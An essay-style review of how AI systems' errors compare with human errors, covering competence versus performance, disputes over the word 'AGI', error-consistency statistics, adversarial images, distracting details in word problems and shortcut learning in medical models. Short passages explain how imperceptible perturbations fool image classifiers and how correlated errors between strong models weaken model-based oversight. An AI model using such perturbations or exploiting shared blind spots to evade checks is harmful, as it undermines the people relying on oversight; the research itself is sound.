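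Systems with the same general level of ability can fail in different ways, but this doesn't establish how different machine and human failures actually are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reason that a radically different process should fail in different ways, and compare the situation to flight, which evolved separately in several lineages. But animals that evolved flight separately can still fail in the same way, as when a bad enough storm grounds both birds and bats. Their defence of the blundering classifier also doesn't extend to a system that blunders across a large share of everyday tasks, since such a system achieves fewer goals and is less generally intelligent by their own definition. Even a single blind spot can make a system unfit for a particular job. A fruit-packing plant has good reason to reject a system that cannot tell strawberries from poodles, whatever its general intelligence.

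### Competence, performance and anthropocentric bias

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material but panics in the exam performs badly despite having it. Competence differs from capability as defined earlier, because capability refers to stated conditions, which may be far from ideal.

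Psychologists use the distinction to explain away both successes and failures in people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models nearly always use it to explain away successes. They see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, the tendency to hold models to human standards without good reason and to refuse to recognise abilities that differ from ours. This bias comes in two forms.

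They call one auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability under test. Other things can cause a failure:

- *An extra demand in the task.* Hu and Frank tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Checking which sentence a model found more probable often gave better results than asking it which was better English. The direct question tests the ability to make explicit judgements about grammar as well as sensitivity to grammar.
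- *Unequal conditions.* One team found that people beat models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received nothing. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.
- *Too little computation.* An experimental model had to work out whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big in a sentence about making lamps. It preferred the wrong answer after a few internal steps and the right one after more.
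- *Interference.* A small network learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic, but answers that it had memorised earlier went on disrupting its results for a while.

The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model whose results match or beat ours must lack real competence if it gets them in a different way. Millière and Rathkopf use the example of addition. A model that looks up memorised sums isn't competent, because it fails on any sum outside its table, but one that has learned a general procedure is, even if no person adds that way. They say competence depends on how general and flexible the procedure is, rather than how closely it resembles ours.

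A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to separate competence from performance. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf note that people also have to count, but that counting may hardly hold them back, especially if they can look at the shuffled alphabet.

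Both sides accept that the models did worse on shuffled alphabets, and someone who needs the puzzles solved can act on that before anyone explains it. The diagnosis is still useful because it predicts other cases. If the models fail because they have trouble counting, a counting tool should let them solve the shuffled puzzles, and they should also struggle with counting tasks that don't involve analogy. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that such explanations need independent evidence, which researchers rarely provide even for people. Without it, a defender can blame any failure on the prompt. Even a correct excuse may not help. A driving examiner is right to fail a nervous learner who drives perfectly well when nobody is watching, because the learner will also be nervous around other road users.

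Millière and Rathkopf argue that research has to begin with human abilities but should use them as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement. They are answering an objection to their criticism of chauvinism. The objection is that human thought may be the only proper yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that runs on language and models learn from human text. They reply that if an ability were defined partly by how brains physically work, models would lack it by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. The same reasoning applies equally to errors. Human mistakes are a sensible place to start looking for a model's mistakes, but a tester who stops there will miss the ones humans don't make.

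### How much of the quarrel is about a word

Some of the disagreement disappears once people say what they mean. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers retells William James's story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what a term means, and partly verbal when the parties also disagree about something else.

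He offers a way to find out, which he calls the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence from the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they find one, they should argue about that. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal, except in rare cases where the term is so basic that nothing can replace it. When the question has the form "What is X?", the parties give each side's definition its own label, such as freedom₁ and freedom₂, and check whether they disagree about either.

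In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues, argued that language models already have human-level intelligence. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) put the question to readers and drew 51 responses. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, one reader thought the argument depended on behaviourism and the Turing test. The article also counts a system as having a world model as long as it can work out how things would turn out under different conditions. Another reader thought this conflicted with John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for handling Chinese symbols and gives fluent answers without understanding what they mean.

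World model₁ here means the ability to predict, and world model₂ means that ability plus real understanding. Experiments can show how well models predict in unfamiliar circumstances, and the results would help forecast failures. Whether prediction amounts to understanding is partly a question about what "understanding" means and, if Searle is right, partly a question about minds. But in his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle supposed that the room's answers were as good as a Chinese speaker's. Whatever the room lacks therefore makes no difference to its answers, so knowing about it cannot help anyone predict mistakes.

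The Turing test produces similar disagreements. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) reports that some people think language models have passed and infer that they show signs of intelligence, others accept the pass but deny the intelligence, and still others deny the pass. People who accept the pass and disagree only about intelligence can agree on everything that happened in the conversations. Similarly, if Brockman and Marcus couldn't use the term "AGI" for GPT-6 Astra, they would still have the same benchmark scores. They might still disagree about how the model will cope with open-ended work, but that is a disagreement about its failures.

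"Proof" has recently become another disputed word. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, respond that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight. If they and their opponents stopped using the word, they could agree that the hypothesis is true and that the argument gives people little insight. They would still disagree about what mathematics is for, which is a serious question but a different one from whether the AI made a mistake.

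Chalmers allows that words sometimes matter. A court has to decide what counts as murder, and calling an act torture changes how people respond to it. The meaning of "AGI" also mattered while Microsoft's contract rights depended on it. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* adds that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, because they are claiming that careful people have been arguing about nothing. The examples here support a weaker claim, close to that of van Duijn and colleagues, who consider the dispute over understanding partly about words and leave open how robustly the models grasp concepts.

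### If understanding predicts how a system generalises

Mitchell would reject the idea that a verdict on intelligence reveals little about failures. Her essay argues that investigating the nature of a system's intelligence is crucial to deciding what to trust it with and how to supervise it. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with her by making the same case about whether models reason as humans do. According to van Duijn and colleagues, about half of the language researchers in one 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* and called for distinguishing modes of understanding.

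Her argument is strong. A pupil who understands multiplication can multiply numbers she has never seen, while a pupil who has only memorised the tables gets stuck after twelve times twelve. A teacher who knows which pupil is which can predict where each will fail. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. If he is right, many odd failures may share a single cause, and we would miss it by listing them one at a time.

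This objection partly succeeds. Findings about how a system works help predict its failures, so step 3 holds only for a verdict given without such findings. The teacher's forecast depends on knowing that one pupil memorised the tables up to twelve. Knowing only that "she doesn't understand multiplication" would have helped much less. Mitchell infers from models' unhumanlike errors that whatever internal models they have are not like ours, and anyone who reaches a verdict that way has to study the failures first.

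Researchers can sometimes examine a system's internal activity instead. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found that its internal activity encoded the state of the board. When they edited this encoding, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is good evidence that the network tracks the position, and it gives some reason to expect legal moves in new games. Saying that the network tracks the position is also much more specific than saying that it understands Othello. So far, most evidence of this kind comes from small models and narrow tasks.

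### If one ability lies behind everything

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace many disagreements about AI to two views of intelligence that researchers seldom state. Realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to its setting, and that no common measure covers them. They draw opposite conclusions from the same failures. When GPT-4 struggled with long-term planning, Bubeck and colleagues, whom Oldenburg and colleagues class as realists, interpreted this as a sign of missing components that further training could supply. Pluralists see such failures as signs of a mismatch between statistical pattern matching and human thought.

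If the realists are right, cataloguing failures may be a waste of effort. The failures would share one cause, too little intelligence, and would shrink together as developers supplied more of it. Tracking the overall level of intelligence would make more sense, especially for anyone who fears a system that outthinks people at everything. Recent progress gives this view some support. The leading models saturated ARC-AGI-3 within months, and newer models make far fewer of the decoding errors that GPT-4 made.

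Other results fit the view less well. Inkling 2 Small's success on ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over to ARC-AGI-3, though its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles. KataGo still had its blind spot despite its superhuman strength, but a realist could answer that a Go program was never general. Realism is also too weak a claim to support the objection. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that someone can believe in an optimal form of intelligence without ranking all systems on a single scale, because different systems may be the best possible under different limits on time or memory. Two such systems could still fail in different places.

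Even if failures do become rarer together, it still matters where the remaining ones occur. Suppose a hospital's system reads 100,000 X-rays a year and its error rate falls from 5% to 1%. The system still makes 1,000 mistakes a year. The hospital may reasonably accept them if they are scattered at random, but if most of them are on children's wrists, it should have a doctor read those X-rays. The error rate is 1% in both cases, so the hospital can't use it to tell which case it is in.

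The realist forecast remains viable as a claim about how often systems fail, and experiments can test it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. The stronger the correlations, the better an overall score will predict error rates. Realists are also right that not all danger comes from mistakes. A system that pursued a harmful goal without error would be more dangerous than one that made mistakes, which is a reason to measure capability as well as failures.

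Pluralists expect systematic failures to resist engineering, but new models have removed some of these failures. Oldenburg and colleagues also concede that if every successful way of coping counts as intelligence, the word applies to everything and so cannot explain anything. They suggest that it is then more useful to study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others.

### If the word itself misleads

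In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) object to the term AGI, which they call a vague signifier. They argue that taking the idea seriously suggests that a program which is good at one thing, such as predicting words, can also do important social and economic work. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, they note, suggested that AI could solve the state's traffic and homelessness problems, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that AGI would solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They write about officials and executives, but a hospital that hears a product described as nearly AGI could also assume that being good at one task makes it good at others.

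On this view, arguing about the word "intelligence" is safety work, because the word makes people expect the wrong failures. Mitchell makes a related point about the field's name, which she says could be called its original sin. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to call the field "complex information processing". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training on copyrighted text by comparing it to a person reading textbooks. Mitchell thinks nobody could make that argument about a library.

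This is a sound objection to the claim that disputes over the word are always a distraction. When a label influences a purchase or a law, its meaning matters, as Chalmers would accept. But a better label would not reveal where a system fails. A hospital that bought a "complex information processor" would know no more about its errors, and might well come to expect the faults of an ordinary tool. Descriptions that play down a system's abilities can mislead too. Hanna and Bender gave a system that predicts words as their example of a program that is good at one thing. A regulator who relied on that description in 2025 would not have expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis the following year.

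## Experiments that compare machine errors with human errors

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued on general grounds that an unfamiliar intelligence should make errors few people would make. Experimenters can test this by giving people and machines the same items and comparing which ones each gets wrong. The results vary with the task and have changed over time. The image-recognition networks of the 2010s shared few mistakes with people. In one such comparison, the best models of 2026 share about as many mistakes with people as people share with one another, but in other tests current models miscount objects that people count easily.

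### A measure of shared mistakes

Two accurate readers will agree on most cases whatever methods they use, so a raw count of agreements shows little. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters. They call the result error consistency. It measures how far two decision makers err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

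κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases that both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share they would reach if their errors were unrelated. For readers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two readers judge the same 1,000 cases and each gets 900 right, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each makes 100 errors, and κ depends on how many cases both get wrong.

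| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ | First reader's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 900 | 100 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 810 | 10 | 0.82 | 0 | 90 |
| Never shared | 800 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 100 |

Both readers score 90% in every row, but the second reader catches none of the first reader's errors in the first row and all of them in the last. At this accuracy, the number of shared errors is 10 + 90κ, so κ can be used to estimate how many of the first reader's errors the second would miss.

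The measure κ records only whether each answer is right, so if one reader calls a cat a dog and another calls it a car, they count as agreeing. A high κ doesn't prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list. The measure is also unstable when errors are rare. If two readers each make six errors on 160 pictures, having one more of those errors in common raises κ by about 0.17. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) deals with this uncertainty, which matters more as models become more accurate.

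### Recognising altered pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the main experiments, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. Ordinary photographs produce few errors, so most of the pictures were altered. Some were line drawings or black silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

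On the pictures that mixed shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. If all of them were 90% accurate, as in the example above, a person would misclassify about 40 of every 100 pictures that another person got wrong, but only about 16 of every 100 that ResNet-50 got wrong. κ was much higher, at 0.711, between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network that its designers had modelled on the brain and called the best available model of part of the primate visual system. At 90% accuracy, each of these networks would misclassify about 74 of every 100 pictures that the other got wrong. CORnet-S's κ with people was no higher than ResNet-50's, and slightly lower than that of AlexNet, a network from 2012.

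More accurate networks made more humanlike errors on the silhouettes, where shape is the only cue, but not on the mixed pictures or the line drawings.

This difference fits an explanation called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training or test data but not in general. Training rewards a network for giving the right label, whatever cue it uses. Photographs of elephants nearly always show elephant skin, so a network can learn to recognise the skin and largely ignore the shape. An ordinary test won't expose this if its photographs come from the same source as the training data, because the skin is there too. The shortcut fails when someone puts elephant skin on the outline of a cat. The experiment that supplied the mixed pictures had already found that networks trained on ImageNet tended to rely on texture. Networks that learn from the same photographs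 may well learn the same shortcuts, which would help explain why they agree with one another so closely. A medical model could likewise learn to use the make of scanner as a shortcut.

Models trained on much larger collections of pictures came closer to people but did not match them. *LAION-C* (2025) tested some of these models on heavily distorted images and found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 between them and people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, suspected that such comparisons mixed mild distortions with hopeless ones, so they ranked distortions by how far each one lowered human accuracy. At the severe end, people were guessing and their errors hardly overlapped even with each other's, so there was no reason to expect a model's errors to match them. At the more useful levels, models trained on pictures paired with text were the most consistently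 humanlike, though none came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones, on the same silhouettes and compared their answers with those of the same ten people. Of these models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of the 34 had a κ as high as the average between two people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human average, still far above the near-zero values that older networks had scored on other altered pictures. Errors on this task have therefore become more like human ones, but accuracy alone doesn't bring this about. The correlation between the 45 models' rankings by accuracy and by κ was only 0.38.

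The test used only 80 silhouettes. People get about three-quarters of them right, so a model that beats them makes fewer than about 20 errors, and the exact order of the top four models means little. Athreya and Malladi also tried three other tasks, such as picking the odd one out from a set of coloured marks, and the models that behaved most like people on one task were often ordinary on the next. A model's humanlike errors with silhouettes are therefore weak evidence about its errors with charts. Human errors are also not always a consistent standard. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025), two groups judged whether pairs of objects matched. The two groups' errors agreed only weakly, and the model's errors agreed with theirs even less.

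### Changes too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the small change to a picture that would most increase a network's error. They found changes that people could hardly see but that made the network misclassify the picture. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures, so the errors didn't come from the quirks of one network. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples.

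Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples work because many small effects add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, and the network roughly sums a weighted contribution from each. An attacker can shift every number by an invisible amount in the direction that favours the wrong answer, and together the tiny effects make a large one. This account gave them a fast way to make adversarial examples, and training a network on these reduced its errors on handwritten digits. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that works on ordinary pictures but is exposed by unusual ones.

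Five years later, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave nearly the opposite reading in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that networks detect real patterns that help predict the label but make no sense to people, and that an attacker alters those patterns. In one experiment, roughly described, the team changed a picture of a dog invisibly until a network called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did the same for a whole training set, so that every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures could still recognise cats in unaltered pictures, so it must have learned something true about cats from pictures that look like dogs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the results, describes a second experiment in which the team removed the easily altered patterns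 from the training pictures. Networks trained on what remained were harder to fool but less accurate on normal photographs.

Unlike the elephant-skin shortcut, the patterns keep working on new photographs until somebody tampers with them. A network that uses them has learned more than Goodfellow's comparison to a façade suggests. But on either reading, an intruder could defeat a security camera with a change that no guard would notice.

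Later work found some truth in both. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit predictive patterns from those that are bugs, or blind spots in one particular network. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many of the invisible patterns are entangled with visible ones, so they may be less alien than they seem. The weakness seems to be widespread among networks of this design, judging by the title of a theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). These results are about image classifiers and don't show how easily an attacker could fool a model such as Gemini 4 this way.

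The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares adversarial images to optical illusions and reports that some images that fool networks also fool people who see them only briefly. People recover when they have more time, but running a classifier again on the same image doesn't improve its answer, because it processes the same numbers in the same way each time.

### Irrelevant facts in word problems

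*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Apple researchers, turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark into templates and made 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the reasoning required. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, perhaps because the originals had leaked into the models' training data.

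"GSM-Symbolic" also tested models on math problems with an added statement that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. With such statements added, the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell by more than 65%, and o1-preview, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, also did significantly worse. Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement, although a few weaker ones improved considerably.

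This looks like another shortcut. Nearly every number in a school math problem is needed to solve it, and a phrase like "smaller than" often signals subtraction, so a model can do well by turning each statement into an operation. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw models treat any mention of a discount as a multiplication, whatever the context. They concluded that language models probably match patterns from their training data rather than truly reason.

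That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The main experiments included no people, and pupils have a similar habit. In a classroom experiment in Grenoble around 1980, researchers told young children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Most of the children worked out an age from those numbers. More direct evidence comes from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compared people and language models on the same everyday sentences with a word missing. Changing one other word could make both groups more or less accurate. Both did well on a sentence about Ali and a wagon, but both failed to see that the soup in another sentence was getting colder. People tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same questions again, so inattention can't explain every error.

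In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model from Meta. Apple never released its set of problems with irrelevant statements, so they made their own. They copied internal activity from one problem into another and observed when this changed the answer, which showed what the model had worked out by each of its 80 layers. The model first sets aside story details such as names, then plans which operations to use, then fills in the numbers, and finally calculates.

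The irrelevant statement disrupts the planning step. Qu and Gomes traced the disruption to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong plan and others pushed against it. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures. Switching off either group made the model fail problems it normally solves. So Llama-3.3-70B has an orderly procedure for word problems, but irrelevant statements easily disrupt one step of it. Errors like the one with the kiwis therefore don't prove that a model only matches patterns.

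Irrelevant information still distracts models newer than those Apple tested. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four irrelevant facts to school math problems in Bengali and found that neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 handled them reliably. *DAGGER* (2026) also tested distraction on Bengali problems. The accuracy of reasoning models fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, while that of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small non-reasoning model, fell by up to 41.

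*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on 11 benchmarks covering much more than arithmetic. The researchers placed irrelevant material before each question and measured the drop in the average score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, a random document cut the average by 9%, an unrelated chat history by 20%, and a misleading passage written to resemble the question by 38%. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also lost between 15% and 34%, depending on the material. The losses varied widely between benchmarks. On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 88% to between 81% and 83%. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the misleading passage cut its score from 87% to 37%. A good misleading passage might well fool a person too, but an unrelated chat history should make little difference to anyone who can see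 that it is unrelated.

### Failures at tasks people find easy

People who supervise a machine tend to check the hard cases and accept the easy ones unchecked. This works only if the machine is reliable on the cases people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest being 2023 versions of GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. For each task they used a measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or the popularity of a city, and calibrated it with people's estimates of how likely the average person would be to fail.

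Items that people expected to be harder were also harder for the models, which counts against the idea that machine errors are completely unlike human ones. But no level of difficulty was low enough to rule out errors. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed on "3913 + 92 =". GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The newer models also declined to answer much less often, and many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, the checkers often accepted wrong ones. Easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple, were the only items on which both the models and the checkers rarely made mistakes.

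Zhou and colleagues left out reasoning models, which soon became standard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues), a Google DeepMind test from November 2026, covers 18 newer ones. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts in groups of four near-identical versions, for example asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a group only if at least three of four people solved its original version without tools. Each model tried every prompt six times.

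| Model | Single attempts correct | Chance of 16 correct answers in a row on a group (4 attempts at each version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

On single attempts, the leading models did better than the people, who got 90.8% of the original versions right. They did so even though the selection of prompts favoured people: Kelly and colleagues dropped the groups that people found hard and kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The models do worse in the second column, but people would also struggle to meet that standard, although nobody tested them on repeated attempts. Someone who gets 91% of prompts right would get all four versions right only about 68% of the time if their errors were independent.

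People and models found different tasks hard. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, where people were least accurate, they scored 76% and the models averaged 98%. On vision tasks, where people were most accurate, they scored 84% and the models averaged 83%. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always solved it. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest for people and the hardest for models. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, though many were near misses, such as a count off by one.

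Zhou's finding and Kelly's can both be true, because Zhou and colleagues compared items within a task, while Kelly and colleagues compared kinds of task. A long sum is harder than a short one for both people and models, even if sums in general are easier for models than for people. Kelly and colleagues' choice of prompts may also have exaggerated the reversal. A logic puzzle has to be fiddly before a good model fails it, and people fail fiddly puzzles too, but a model can fail on a picture of overlapping keys that is trivial for a person.

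The leading models have largely stopped making the simple arithmetic errors of 2023, and their remaining errors are mostly visual. More reasoning time does little to fix these, since a model that has misread a picture can keep reasoning from the misreading. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from high to low reasoning effort, its chance of a perfect run fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical tasks but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

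Traces of the older shortcuts also remain. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model either gave the textbook solution to a famous riddle even though the prompt had changed a key detail, or accepted a false premise. Similarly, three out of four human volunteers named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

A model's failure on one prompt was only weak evidence that it would fail the other three near-identical versions in the group. In most of the groups where a leading model made any error, the errors came from just one version.

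### Models that repeat each other's mistakes

When one model failed a version, the rest often did too, even if they came from different companies. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few failures. Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks are more consistent with each other than people are, and *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) found a similar pattern in chart reading. The networks read charts more accurately than people, but each network's errors were more like the other networks' errors than like people's.

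Among language models, this similarity grows with ability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how capable models are and how similar their errors are, after correcting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often with more accurate models and with models from the same developer. Some of this may come from the questions, since good models, like good students, may all choose a wrong option that is nearly right.

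*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower the correlation. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. That range comes from earlier research and might differ on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

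Models' errors can become more like people's and more like each other's at the same time, since any two systems that fail on the same cases as people will also tend to fail on the same cases as each other. The evidence that models' errors are becoming more like each other's covers language, forecasting and charts, whereas the evidence that they are becoming more like people's comes mainly from object recognition, and even there only from some models.

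Both trends affect who should check a machine's work. A second model is a poor checker if it shares the first one's mistakes, and on this evidence the strongest models may be the least independent. A person is a better checker as long as the machine's errors differ from human ones. If the errors become more human, people, including doctors who check medical models, will find them easier to anticipate but will catch fewer of them. The estimates from κ assume that the second reader judges each case without seeing the first reader's answer. The people who checked answers for Zhou and colleagues did see them, and they often failed to catch wrong ones.

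## Medical models tested with altered questions and missing images

People who check a medical model's work need to know what kinds of mistakes to look for, and an exam score is little help with that. GPT-5 correctly answered 95.6% of the questions on MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing questions, according to *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*. Other researchers have stress-tested the same model by changing or removing part of the input to see whether the answer changes as it should. GPT-5 did badly on several of these tests, and its faults resemble some that doctors and engineers had found years earlier in much simpler networks.

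### Rulers and hospitals

Narla and colleagues (2018) belonged to the Stanford group that built one of the first networks to match dermatologists at recognising skin cancer. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, they reported that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appeared more often with cancerous lesions in the training photographs. The ruler was a shortcut, like the elephant skin in ImageNet, and it would fail when a doctor measured a harmless mole.

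Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured a similar effect in chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using films from two American sources, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH films, so a network could do well just by identifying a film's source. A network could do that more than 99.9% of the time.

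The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new films from the same two sources, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every film with pneumonia above every film without it scores 1. It scored 0.82 on films from Indiana, where the clue was useless. Ranking the original films by source alone would have scored 0.86.

### Six stress tests from Microsoft Research

A language model that takes pictures can also go wrong by answering from the words and hardly using the picture. A team at Microsoft Research, whose image-swapping test came up earlier as a way to make "understanding" testable, looked for this in GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models. Most of the questions came from picture quizzes for doctors in two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in June 2026, but the figures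 below are from the 2025 preprint.

The team first removed the pictures and changed nothing else. GPT-5's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions, and from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions. Scoring well without the pictures is not necessarily a fault in the model. Many JAMA questions describe the patient so fully that a doctor could answer without the picture, and specialists who rated the benchmarks for the team judged JAMA mostly solvable from the text. But this means that a score of 87% on questions with pictures doesn't prove that the model reads pictures well, though a buyer could easily think it does.

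**Removing an image the question depends on.** The team then removed the images from 175 NEJM questions that need them. The full text of one is "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five diseases. Guessing among five options would get 20% right, or 35 of the 175. GPT-5 got 37.7%, or 66, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored about the same. GPT-4o, an older model, got 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which was the right response even though it earned no marks.

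The prompt told the models to reply only with one of the options, so they couldn't refuse without disobeying it. That excuses some of the guessing but doesn't explain how the guesses beat chance. The models may have seen these published quizzes in training, or they may have learned what sort of disease quiz writers like to ask about, which could also help a well-prepared medical student beat chance.

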